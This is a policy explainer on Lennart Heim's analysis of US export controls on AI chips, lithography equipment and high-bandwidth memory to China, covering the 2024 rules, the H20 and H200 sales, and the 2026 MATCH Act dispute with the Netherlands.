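# Lennart Heim on controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory

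## What does it take to make an AI chip, and where can the supply be cut off?

Export controls are a government's rules about which goods and technologies may go to which foreign buyers. Since 2018 the United States has used them to keep advanced computer chips, and the means of making such chips, out of China. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on semiconductors and AI policy in Washington, DC, studies how these controls affect China's supply of computing power. He worked at the policy institute RAND from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, and led its research on computing power. He thinks the controls matter mainly because they limit how many good AI chips China can make or buy. He focuses on three points where outsiders can cut off that supply: the machines that make chips, the factories of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and a special kind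 of memory called high-bandwidth memory.

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models. Data centres buy it as a package of several pieces of silicon. One or more logic dies do the calculations, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold the data and feed it to them. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, according to the research group Epoch AI. Different factories make these parts, often in different countries, and some steps can be done by only one firm or a handful. Such a step is a chokepoint, because if those firms refuse to supply, every later step stops.

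### Printing the logic die

A chip begins as a design file. Nvidia dominates this step. Sastry, Heim and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90 per cent in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), using figures from 2021 to 2023. But design is a poor place to cut China off, because the Chinese electronics company Huawei has its own engineers and its own line of AI chips, called Ascend. Those engineers do need specialised design software, and American firms lead that market. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, told those firms they needed a licence to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies, according to the Congressional Research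 Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

A foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by other firms, manufactures the chip from the design file. It coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects the pattern of one layer onto the film through a mask, etches the pattern into the material below, and deposits new material, then repeats the process for dozens of layers. Finer patterns fit more transistors on a die, which matters for AI chips because a die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres.

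The foundry for advanced logic chips is nearly always TSMC. In 2020 it held about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, according to Sastry and colleagues, and Samsung held the rest. (The nanometre labels are now names for process generations, not measurements of the chip.) Samsung can buy the same machines as TSMC and has made chips for decades, so its small share suggests that much of TSMC's lead comes from accumulated skill. China's leading foundry, SMIC, is further behind. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

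TSMC depends in turn on ASML, a Dutch company and the world's only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the most advanced of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. EUV took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML relies on Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers that drive the light source, and both suppliers are hard to replace. A newcomer would have to reproduce their work in addition to ASML's.

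DUV machines can still print finer patterns than a single exposure allows. In one exposure, lines less than roughly 80 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre, blur together. The factory therefore splits a dense layer into two sparser patterns on separate masks. It exposes and etches the first, then exposes the second shifted by half the line spacing, so that the new lines fall in the gaps. Alternatively, it prints widely spaced lines, coats their side walls with a thin film and removes the lines, which leaves two strips of film for each original line, or four if the process is repeated. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, in 2018, did not use EUV, and by 2023 SMIC was making a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's phones.

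A layer that needs four exposures has to go through the lithography machine four times, with extra rounds of etching, deposition and inspection, so a factory makes fewer wafers a month with the same equipment. Yield, the share of dies that work, also falls, because each added step can leave a defect and the successive patterns must line up to within a few nanometres.

Large dies make this worse. In the simplest model, a die of area *A* works with probability e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. If a good EUV line leaves 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a strained DUV line leaves 0.3, then 51 per cent of 665-square-millimetre dies work on the EUV line and 14 per cent on the DUV line. For 400-square-millimetre dies, the shares are 67 and 30 per cent. These defect densities are illustrative, as SMIC does not publish its yields. Designers can also rescue some bad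 dies by switching off the faulty parts. Still, Huawei has moved to smaller dies. Its Ascend 910C had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them reportedly from TSMC, while the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason.

A country without EUV lithography can still make AI chips, but each working die takes more machine time and wastes more silicon. Epoch AI also expects this method to take SMIC no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

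### Memory and packaging

While the foundry makes the logic, a memory maker produces the HBM. It stacks and bonds thin dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with electrical pathways running vertically through the silicon. Data can then travel straight through the stack instead of around the edges of the chips. Micron says its newest generation, HBM4, has a bandwidth of more than 2.8 terabytes per second.

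A stack of HBM works only if every layer is attached correctly. If each of twelve layers has a 99 per cent chance of going on correctly, about 89 per cent of stacks work; at 95 per cent, only 54 per cent do. This helps explain why so few firms make HBM. According to *High Bandwidth Memory*, a RAND primer that Heim co-wrote (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026), only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States produce it at a globally competitive scale, and its complex manufacturing is concentrated in a handful of facilities in East Asia. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only now increasing its HBM production, and Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the best.

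The three leaders cannot expand quickly either. They have met the demand from AI partly by moving production away from standard DRAM, and AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) attributes an estimated 50 per cent rise in DRAM costs in the last quarter of 2025 largely to that shift.

Packaging joins the logic dies to the HBM stacks. They sit side by side on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, which provides thousands of very short connections, more than a circuit board has room for. TSMC leads in packaging too, and capacity is scarce enough that the think tank IFP lists advanced packaging, along with advanced logic wafers and HBM, among the inputs that leading American AI chips compete for. A failed package can waste the good dies and memory inside it.

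### Why bandwidth limits the running of models

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from or write to its memory each second. It matters most when a model is answering users, because of how language models produce text.

A model first processes the whole prompt in one pass. The chip reads each of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and applies it to thousands of words at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic for every byte it reads. The model then writes its answer one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. For each new token, the chip must reread the weights and a stored record of the conversation so far, so it does very little arithmetic per byte.

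Nvidia's B300 can compute far faster than it can read memory. On paper it performs 13.5 quadrillion four-bit operations a second and reads 8 terabytes a second, so it could do almost 1,700 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Serving a single user takes only four operations per byte of weights, because a byte holds two four-bit weights and each needs one multiplication and one addition. The logic would therefore be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Data centres partly solve this by serving hundreds of users together, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. But it must still read each user's conversation record separately.

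Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT share the same compute die, but the 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second from cheaper memory, while the 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second. If a model has 100 gigabytes of weights and uses all of them for every token, reading them once takes 62.5 milliseconds on the 950PR and 25 on the 950DT. A single user could therefore get at most 16 tokens a second from the 950PR and 40 from the 950DT. Huawei aims the 950PR at processing prompts and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, so a shortage of HBM mainly limits how fast models can generate answers. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that running models already took up most of the world's AI computing.

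### Why chips are easier to control than software

Heim was one of eight primary authors of that 2024 paper, which sets out the general case for governing AI through its hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and can't be withdrawn once they are public. The paper cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, however, are physical objects, and whoever holds one can keep others from using it. Officials can count chips and compare them by their published specifications. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much power. One with 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling.

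Much the same is true of cars or refrigerators, but the argument is strong for chips because their supply chain is concentrated. A government that wants to limit advanced AI chips has to reach one maker of EUV machines, one dominant foundry and three memory firms. It can also leave most of the industry alone, since the paper estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022. The controls target these data-centre chips. In a 2023 interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Heim said people imagine that the controls concern the chips in tanks and rockets, which are "closer to one in your washing machine".

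The paper cites export controls to show that governments already act on computing power, but explicitly does not call them wise or effective. It also notes that the market's present concentration could change. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability, although the paper says the most capable models will probably keep needing more. Some specialised models need relatively little. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the training computation of GPT-4. Buyers can also smuggle chips, rent them abroad or use larger numbers of weaker ones.

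The objection most relevant to China is that the controls strengthen its incentive to build a supply chain with no American part in it, which would end American leverage. Critics quoted in the paper saw SMIC's 7-nanometre phone chip as a sign of this. Others replied that China was working towards independence long before 2022, and the record supports them. Beijing's plan to lead in every part of the chip industry by 2030 dates from 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service. That doesn't settle how much the controls have sped up the effort, but they did give Chinese firms a reason to buy from domestic suppliers they might otherwise have passed over.

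### Three kinds of control

The US government can stop the sale of finished chips to China, stop foreign factories from making chips for Chinese designers, or withhold what China needs to make its own chips.

The rules of 7 October 2022 barred selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment and software for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. That kept them under the limit until BIS tightened the rule a year later. Chinese customers can also use chips housed in a data centre in another country. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the newest US rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

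A company that cannot buy chips can design its own and have TSMC make them. Huawei was already on the Entity List, so exports to it needed a licence. To close the TSMC route as well, BIS in 2020 expanded the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The expanded rule covered any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei, and TSMC's factories use such equipment. But a foundry can refuse an order only if it knows who the customer is, and a teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910C.

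The remaining source of supply is production inside China, which needs both chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Dutch government first restricted EUV lithography machines in 2019 when, under American pressure, it did not renew ASML's licence to ship one to a Chinese customer. Equipment controls still depend on such decisions by allies. The rules of December 2024 were the first to restrict exports of advanced HBM to China as a whole, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

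Sastry and colleagues observe that pressure on one part of the chain shifts to the others. Huawei can't get Nvidia's best chips or use TSMC's factories, so it has to rely on SMIC. Huawei's output then depends on how many DUV machines SMIC has and how much HBM Huawei can find. A ban on chip sales cuts deliveries at once, but a ban on equipment sales works more slowly because machines already in Chinese factories keep running. BIS also takes time to write its rules, and the Congressional Research Service warns that companies expecting a new rule may stockpile in the meantime.

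## What did the December 2024 controls change, and why does Heim say they came too late?

On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued new controls on China. They covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Axios' *Commerce Department hits China with sweeping export controls* (2024). Heim supported the limit on HBM, but Chinese firms had known since July that it was coming, and they could still buy the same memory inside a finished Nvidia chip.

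### The limit on HBM

The controls of 2022 and 2023 covered AI chips and left HBM largely alone. Huawei could design its own Ascend chips and fit them with imported memory, mostly from Samsung according to CSIS. BIS closed that route with a new measure, which it set out in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024):

memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack or package (mm²)

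Exporters need a licence to send China any HBM with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. It set the limit per unit of area because chip designers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks, each just under the limit.

HBM2E was already several years old in 2024. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* gives its top speed as 461 gigabytes per second and estimates the area of a stack at 100 to 125 square millimetres. Its bandwidth density is therefore between 3.7 and 4.6 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, roughly twice the limit. To escape the control at that speed, a stack would have to cover more than 230 square millimetres. Micron's HBM4, at 2,800 gigabytes per second, would have to cover more than 1,400, which is bigger than any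 logic die.

A second figure in the rule, 3.3, is the ceiling for a licence exception, though The Next Platform and CSIS both gave it as the threshold. HBM between 2 and 3.3 can go to China without an individual licence if the seller is based in the United States or an allied country, the designer of the finished package buys the memory directly, and the seller ships it straight to the packaging site. The finished package must also normally stay below the limits for AI chips. If the packaging firm is not American or allied, the seller must take the packages back, count the stacks in them, and resolve any discrepancy above 1 per cent before shipping more. The Next Platform estimates that HBM2, which dates from 2016, comes to about 3.1, which is within the range for the exception. Officials told CSIS that they meant to let HBM2 through with strict checks.

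BIS presumes it will deny licenses to sell anything faster to Chinese buyers, including Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so Huawei can't take delivery in Vietnam instead. Because Samsung and SK Hynix make their memory with American equipment, the foreign direct product rule covers them as well as Micron.

### Machines, companies and foreign factories

Withholding HBM from a country achieves little if that country can buy the machines to make it. BIS therefore added controls on equipment for etching the vertical channels that connect the layers of a stack. The new entry covers machines designed to cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2 per cent variation. BIS chose those figures to cover the machines that modern packaging needs but not those for older products.

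It also rewrote its definition of advanced DRAM, which determines the memory factories that face the strictest limits on supplies. The old test measured the spacing of the circuit lines, with a cut-off at 18 nanometres. A factory could stay outside that cut-off and still pack in far more memory by using compact cells or by stacking dies, as HBM does. Under the new test, DRAM is advanced if a memory cell takes up less than 0.0019 square micrometres or if the product holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

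According to CSIS, the equipment list has two tiers. Exporting machines that are useful only for advanced chips to anywhere in China requires a licence. Machines that can make both older and advanced chips are restricted only for certain buyers or purposes. Many of the December additions were in this second tier, and several were added to make repeated exposure with DUV machines harder.

The controls on such machines depend heavily on which buyers BIS has named. Most of the 140 new entries on the Entity List were Chinese equipment makers and their subsidiaries. BIS did not add the memory maker CXMT. It did add XMC, reportedly Huawei's main partner for making HBM, but created a licence exception that allows XMC to buy some older equipment. CSIS thought both decisions raised the risk of a strong Chinese HBM industry.

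Two new foreign direct product rules extended these controls to machines made outside the United States. One covers advanced machines going anywhere in China. The other covers a much longer list of machines, but only when the deal involves certain companies on the Entity List, which BIS marks with a "Footnote 5". Under both rules, American law can apply to a foreign machine just because it contains a chip made with American tools. BIS considers those tools so common in chip factories that it tells exporters to treat the presence of any chip as a warning sign. An etching machine built in Malaysia could therefore need an American licence because of one small controller inside it. Exporters in Japan, the Netherlands and some 30 other countries are largely exempt.

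### Five months' notice

Heim first assessed the controls in February 2025, in an article for RAND with Ashley Lin, a policy fellow there. *DeepSeek's Lesson* argues that the controls had gaps, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had used, and that the answer was to close them. Many commentators had instead taken DeepSeek's recent release of a cheap and capable reasoning model as proof that the controls had failed. Heim and Lin thought BIS was right to restrict HBM, because reasoning models write long chains of text before they answer and so need a lot of memory bandwidth. But the rule came only in December 2024, five months after reports of the plan appeared. In that time, they wrote, China had probably bought enough HBM to keep its chip production going "for a while".

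By April, Heim was putting it more strongly, writing in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that Chinese firms had stockpiled enough for "the next few years" after the industry leaked the restrictions. He listed this with other failures that he thought had the same cause, and summed them up as "too little, too late". BIS took a year to stop sales of the H800, although according to the February article, the Commerce Department had seen its mistake within a month. Chinese companies on the Entity List had also built bridges to neighbouring unlisted buildings and used the advanced equipment there. The December rules did address this, by telling exporters to be suspicious of any factory physically connected to one that makes advanced chips.

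Neither article gives the total number of stacks China bought, but AI Frontiers gives two figures for purchases from Samsung. Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks before the announcement, and Huawei and other Chinese firms reportedly bought another 7 million in the month after it, probably for more than $1 billion. Those 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

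If those figures are right, more than half of the stockpile dates from after the rule was public. BIS issued it on 2 December but did not require companies to comply with the HBM limit until 31 December, to give them time to classify their products and adjust. The purchases in those four weeks were legal. Heim objects to the delay between July and December, but a quicker rule with the same grace period would still have left time for a good deal of buying. The earlier warning also mattered. CSIS notes that Reuters reported the plan in late July and that heavy stockpiling had begun by early August. CXMT reportedly started buying equipment for HBM as early as February 2024, shortly after American commentators had named HBM as a logical next target.

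Heim's statements don't make clear how much the stockpile helped. In April 2025 he wrote that it would last for years, but in August he said on a podcast that China was struggling to get HBM. Both could be true if Huawei was using its stock and couldn't replace it, but he has not published an estimate of how quickly it was running out.

### The same memory inside a finished chip

The December limit applies to HBM sold by itself, but not to HBM that shares a package with a logic die if the package's main function is processing. BIS reasoned that its existing controls on AI chips already covered such products. However, those controls are based on how many operations a chip can perform, both in total and relative to its size, and do not limit memory bandwidth.

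After BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, Nvidia brought out the H20 for the Chinese market, with computation cut to fit under the limit and the best memory then available. Heim and Lin put the H100's computing performance at 6.7 times the H20's. But on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* podcast in August 2025, Heim pointed out that the H20 has six HBM stacks to the H100's five, and a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. The bandwidth of Huawei's 910C is 3.2 terabytes a second.

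If a chip has to read 80 gigabytes of weights for every token, a single user can get at most 50 tokens a second from the H20 and 40 from the 910C. So the H20 is very good for running large models, though Heim says it is poor for training them. There were also rumours of an H20E, which no rule prohibited, with faster memory that Heim thought could reach 5 terabytes a second or more.

Nvidia at one point expected to sell more than a million H20s to China in 2024, according to CSIS. A million H20s contain 6 million HBM stacks, the same number that Huawei and Baidu reportedly stockpiled before the announcement. Huawei can't use those stacks to build chips while they remain in the H20s, but they help Chinese companies serve AI models, which Heim and Lin also wanted to limit. In their February article, Heim and Lin warned that China could get round the HBM controls by buying H20s.

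### The H20 from ban to fee

The Trump administration banned the H20 in April 2025 with an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells a company directly that a product now needs a licence, without first writing a general rule. Heim called the ban a big success. It lasted three months, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In July the administration told Nvidia that it could resume sales, and in August Trump, who had asked for 20 per cent of the revenue, announced that the government would take 15 per cent.

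The case for selling was that Nvidia would take orders away from Huawei and keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software. Heim considered the argument fair but didn't think selling would work. Beijing wants its own chip industry whatever Nvidia does, and SMIC can improve its manufacturing by making phone chips, even without orders for AI chips. Chinese cloud companies were already buying some Ascends in case Washington cut them off again. The number of chips worried him most. American officials thought Huawei would make about 200,000 Ascends in 2025, while Nvidia was expected to sell perhaps a million H20s. He conceded that the sales would matter little if AI turned out not to be decisive in the next four or five years, because the H20 would be obsolete by then.

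Heim disliked the fee more than the sale. He argued that export controls exist for national security, which a share of the revenue does nothing to improve. He said he could have accepted the deal if China had made a real security concession in return. Without one, he would have preferred that American cloud companies rent China the computing power, because they could cut off a customer later.

China had reportedly asked for HBM in the trade talks. Heim said that in Beijing's place he would have asked for HBM before H20s, because it would improve Huawei's chips. He hoped Washington would treat HBM as a red line.

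The argument then moved to a stronger chip, the H200, which has much more memory bandwidth than anything China makes. The administration approved its sale later in 2025, but the chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Almost none arrived for months, and in July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. China was also holding up the chips by approving imports case by case, and the first deliveries under that system came only in August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

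Sales then picked up briefly. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H20 and H200. On 17 November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it was no longer shipping them. Nvidia stopped even though it had American permission, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

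### Has BIS closed the gap?

The exemption for packaged memory also allowed a cruder kind of evasion. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly shipped Samsung HBM to China as part of simple chips that appeared to comply with the rules, so that buyers could recover the memory. AI Frontiers reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis considers this trade contained because the revenues of the firms involved have returned to normal. That is decent evidence about those firms, but weaker evidence about any that might have replaced them. Heim said in August 2025 that HBM smuggling was continuing. He still favoured stricter enforcement, arguing that smuggling is slow and awkward and that any added difficulty leaves China with less HBM.

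The following January, BIS made some corrections to the December rules in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), though its main purpose was to make chip factories check their customers after TSMC had produced dies for Huawei. A year later, removable memory was still enough of a problem that AI Frontiers asked BIS to warn chipmakers and packaging firms about it.

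The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for AI chips in foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It therefore restricts the kind of renting that Heim had preferred to selling. BIS's announcement (2026) does not mention HBM.

### Could the rules have come sooner?

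Heim wants BIS to write rules faster and to have enough staff to do it. The February article calls the bureau "chronically underfunded and understaffed" and proposes that it hire engineers who understand chip hardware and build up its own ability to detect violations. In April he added that the government should understand better what its controls achieve. Neither article names a budget or a deadline, but AI Frontiers backs the president's request for $303 million, a 60 per cent increase. BIS has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, according to CSIS, and depends heavily on companies to police themselves.

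Staff shortages explain only part of the delay. Gina Raimondo, who ran the Commerce Department under Biden, said that before setting a rule she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe. A ban that only American firms obey costs them sales without cutting off China's supply. BIS also tries to avoid disrupting ordinary trade, and it acknowledges that such targeted rules are more complex than broad ones. Heim attributed the Biden administration's failure to ban the H20 partly to the number of people who disagreed and partly to a lack of time.

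Raimondo's argument is strong for chipmaking equipment, because China could buy Japanese or Dutch machines instead, but it is weaker for HBM. Two of the three HBM suppliers are Korean, but BIS claimed authority over them because they use American equipment, and it gave South Korea no exemption. BIS therefore did not need a matching Korean law. It could perhaps have issued the HBM limit months earlier and left the equipment rules until the allies were ready. That would have annoyed the South Korean government, and BIS would still have needed Samsung's cooperation to make the limit work. AI Frontiers favors acting quickly, though it accepts that this loses some allied support.

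The H20 ban needed only a letter, which shows how quickly the government can act when it is dealing with a single American company. But more staff at BIS would not have kept the ban in place, because Trump and Nvidia's chief executive settled the terms for resuming sales.

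## Why do equipment controls depend on the Netherlands and Japan?

An American ban on a machine achieves little if a Dutch or Japanese company sells a similar one. No American company makes the lithography machines that advanced chip factories use. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the EUV machines and ships 90 per cent of the immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Those figures come from *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the Washington think tank AEI. Nikon of Japan makes nearly all the other immersion machines, so Chinese buyers would turn to Nikon if the Netherlands blocked sales and Japan did not.

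American firms compete directly with Japanese ones to supply other parts of the factory. A Chinese foundry that can't buy an etching machine from Lam Research in California can try Tokyo Electron. Machines also need spare parts, software and regular servicing after the sale, and a purely American ban leaves Dutch and Japanese technicians free to keep their own companies' machines running.

Greg Allen of CSIS, like Raimondo, argued in ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* that controls have to be multilateral. He said this was one reason the Biden administration's rules were slow and complicated, since officials had to negotiate with the Japanese and Dutch governments as well as with American industry and each other.

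### An informal deal and a two-year gap

The United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, before the Netherlands or Japan had comparable rules. In January 2023 the three governments met in Washington and reportedly agreed to limit sales of certain lithography machines to China. They never published the terms, and each then wrote its own rules.

Since July 2023, Japan has controlled 23 categories of equipment, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection, according to TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review*. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Later in 2023, it began requiring licences for ASML's better immersion DUV machines, but it did not extend the requirement to other models until September 2024. According to AEI, this gave Chinese chipmakers a two-year window to stockpile.

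The American rules of December 2024 left this arrangement in place. BIS largely exempted exporters in Japan and the Netherlands from its new foreign direct product rules because it expected those governments to apply their own controls. According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, the strictest of the new rules covered sixteen Chinese organisations, including factories connected to Huawei and subsidiaries of SMIC. Dutch and Japanese law therefore mostly determined whether these organisations could buy Dutch or Japanese machines.

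In January 2025 the Netherlands announced that it would require licences for more kinds of measuring and inspection equipment from that April. TrendForce, writing after Congress had taken up a new bill on equipment, still cited the July 2023 list when describing Japan's controls. Washington did not encourage either country by tightening its own controls on chips and equipment, which, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, have had no substantive update since December 2024.

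### What Heim has said about equipment

Heim has said little about how to win over the Dutch and Japanese governments, though he has said a good deal about why equipment matters. On ChinaTalk in August 2025, he credited the first Trump administration with acting early on EUV. He said that if he were running China, he would want EUV machines, but they might be too much to ask for because the ban was so old. He considered HBM a more realistic request because the United States had only recently restricted it.

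Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, remarked in the same conversation that Washington seemed to be moving towards selling AI chips while withholding the machines that make them. Heim thought that if any controls had to be lifted, those on chips should go first. He said he would be "way more on a rampage" over a sale of EUV machines. A shipment of H20s gives China a fixed amount of computing power, and better chips soon outperform them. Lithography machines and HBM help Huawei make better chips of its own, and a lithography machine can be used for many years.

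Heim also worried that, after Nvidia got its deal on the H20, the equipment makers would call the president to lobby him too. The host, Jordan Schneider, doubted that any of them had as much standing with Trump as Nvidia's chief executive. Heim added that Nvidia ought to support strict equipment controls, because such controls make Huawei a weaker competitor.

Heim also described, in April 2025, how Chinese buyers can get around equipment controls by building bridges between listed factories and their unlisted neighbours. This works because the Entity List identifies organisations, sometimes by address. A supplier can deliver a machine to the unlisted building without a licence, and the listed company can then send its wafers across the bridge for the steps that need that machine. BIS's warning about such connections helps only if the exporter knows about the bridge, and a Dutch or Japanese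 exporter answers mainly to its own government.

On ChinaTalk, Heim discussed EUV but not older DUV machines or servicing. Other analysts have made most of the arguments about those.

### Older machines, parts and servicing

Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the allies blocked the best machines and let through the ones SMIC uses. ASML's sales to China, which were legal, came to nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 per cent of its immersion DUV sales. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines that year, so about 90 probably went to China.

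AEI estimates that those 90 machines alone could support several million wafers a year at the 7-nanometre level, which looks like an upper limit. A machine running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour makes 2.4 million passes a year, so 90 of them make about 216 million. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of these take two to four exposures each on DUV machines, for a total of roughly 90 to 120 passes. At that rate, the 90 machines could process roughly 2 million wafers a year. To reach several million, the factory would have to print the coarser layers on other machines. Stops for repairs also reduce output, and some of the buyers make older kinds of chip.

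But a wafer holds dozens of large dies, so there would still be plenty of capacity even if the estimate were several times too high. AEI expects China's several hundred DUV machines to be able to print the 1.6 million logic dies Huawei wants in 2026.

If that is right, a ban on new machines comes late, and the upkeep of existing ones matters more. They need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it on site in China. AEI warns that without limits on servicing, the fleet could keep running indefinitely. Repeated exposure requires very precise alignment, so a machine that wasn't maintained would probably stop being useful for advanced chips well before it broke down. It is hard to say how quickly that would happen, because Chinese technicians could do some of the work themselves and the factories may well have stocks of spare parts.

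Factories can also upgrade a machine after delivery. The December 2024 rules restricted software that adapts DUV machines for repeated exposure, but Chinese engineers have reportedly kept making 7-nanometre chips with ASML's older equipment.

AEI proposes that governments define controlled machines by what they can do, using measures such as lens aperture, wavelength and alignment accuracy, rather than by the buyer's stated use. It also proposes that governments refuse any sale of these machines to China by default and stop companies from servicing the ones already there. A countrywide rule would also address the bridges Heim describes, because it would no longer matter which building took delivery.

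### The American response in 2026

In April 2026 the US government sent letters that halted shipments to Hua Hong, a large Chinese foundry. Letters are a quick way to impose controls, as the H20 ban had shown, but a letter to an American supplier does not stop a foreign competitor from taking the order.

The same month, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill aimed at those competitors. Its main targets are ASML, Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, and its supporters also want to end what they see as unfair treatment of American toolmakers.

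The bill has two main parts. The first bans the sale of "chokepoint" equipment to any buyer in China. The original version named immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. An amendment later removed the blanket ban on the etching tools, according to *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* in Tom's Hardware. The second part restricts sales to every factory run by five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. According to a summary from Senator Kim's office, this includes all their subsidiaries and affiliates. Including CXMT reverses BIS's December 2024 decision to leave it off the Entity List.

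If allies did not adopt equivalent controls within 150 days, Washington would extend the foreign direct product rule to their companies' machines. Washington has some leverage over ASML because the light sources in its machines come from Cymer, a company in California. AEI suggests extending the rule only as a last resort, since allies would see it as overreach and China would probably retaliate.

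The deadline's weakness is that it gives Chinese buyers five months' notice, the same length as the gap that Heim blames for the HBM stockpile. ASML can't build lithography machines as fast as Samsung can ship memory, which limits the damage, but Chinese factories could still order machines and spare parts early.

By December the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators had softened the section on servicing, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a ban.

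That change could matter more than anything else in the bill. If China already has enough machines, the law's effect will depend largely on servicing, and the Commerce Department would decide how much servicing to allow. The department has not substantially tightened its own equipment rules for two years.

The Dutch government objects to the whole approach. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). According to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions about export controls, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill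 "extremely unwise". People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet with an obvious interest in the dispute, but the Dutch position is clear enough. Berendsen's view is compatible with having strict export controls.

### Do the controls speed up China's own toolmaking?

ASML argues that cutting China off would backfire by making Chinese companies develop their own equipment faster, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Dutch members of parliament warned Congress in a letter that the United States risks undermining the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

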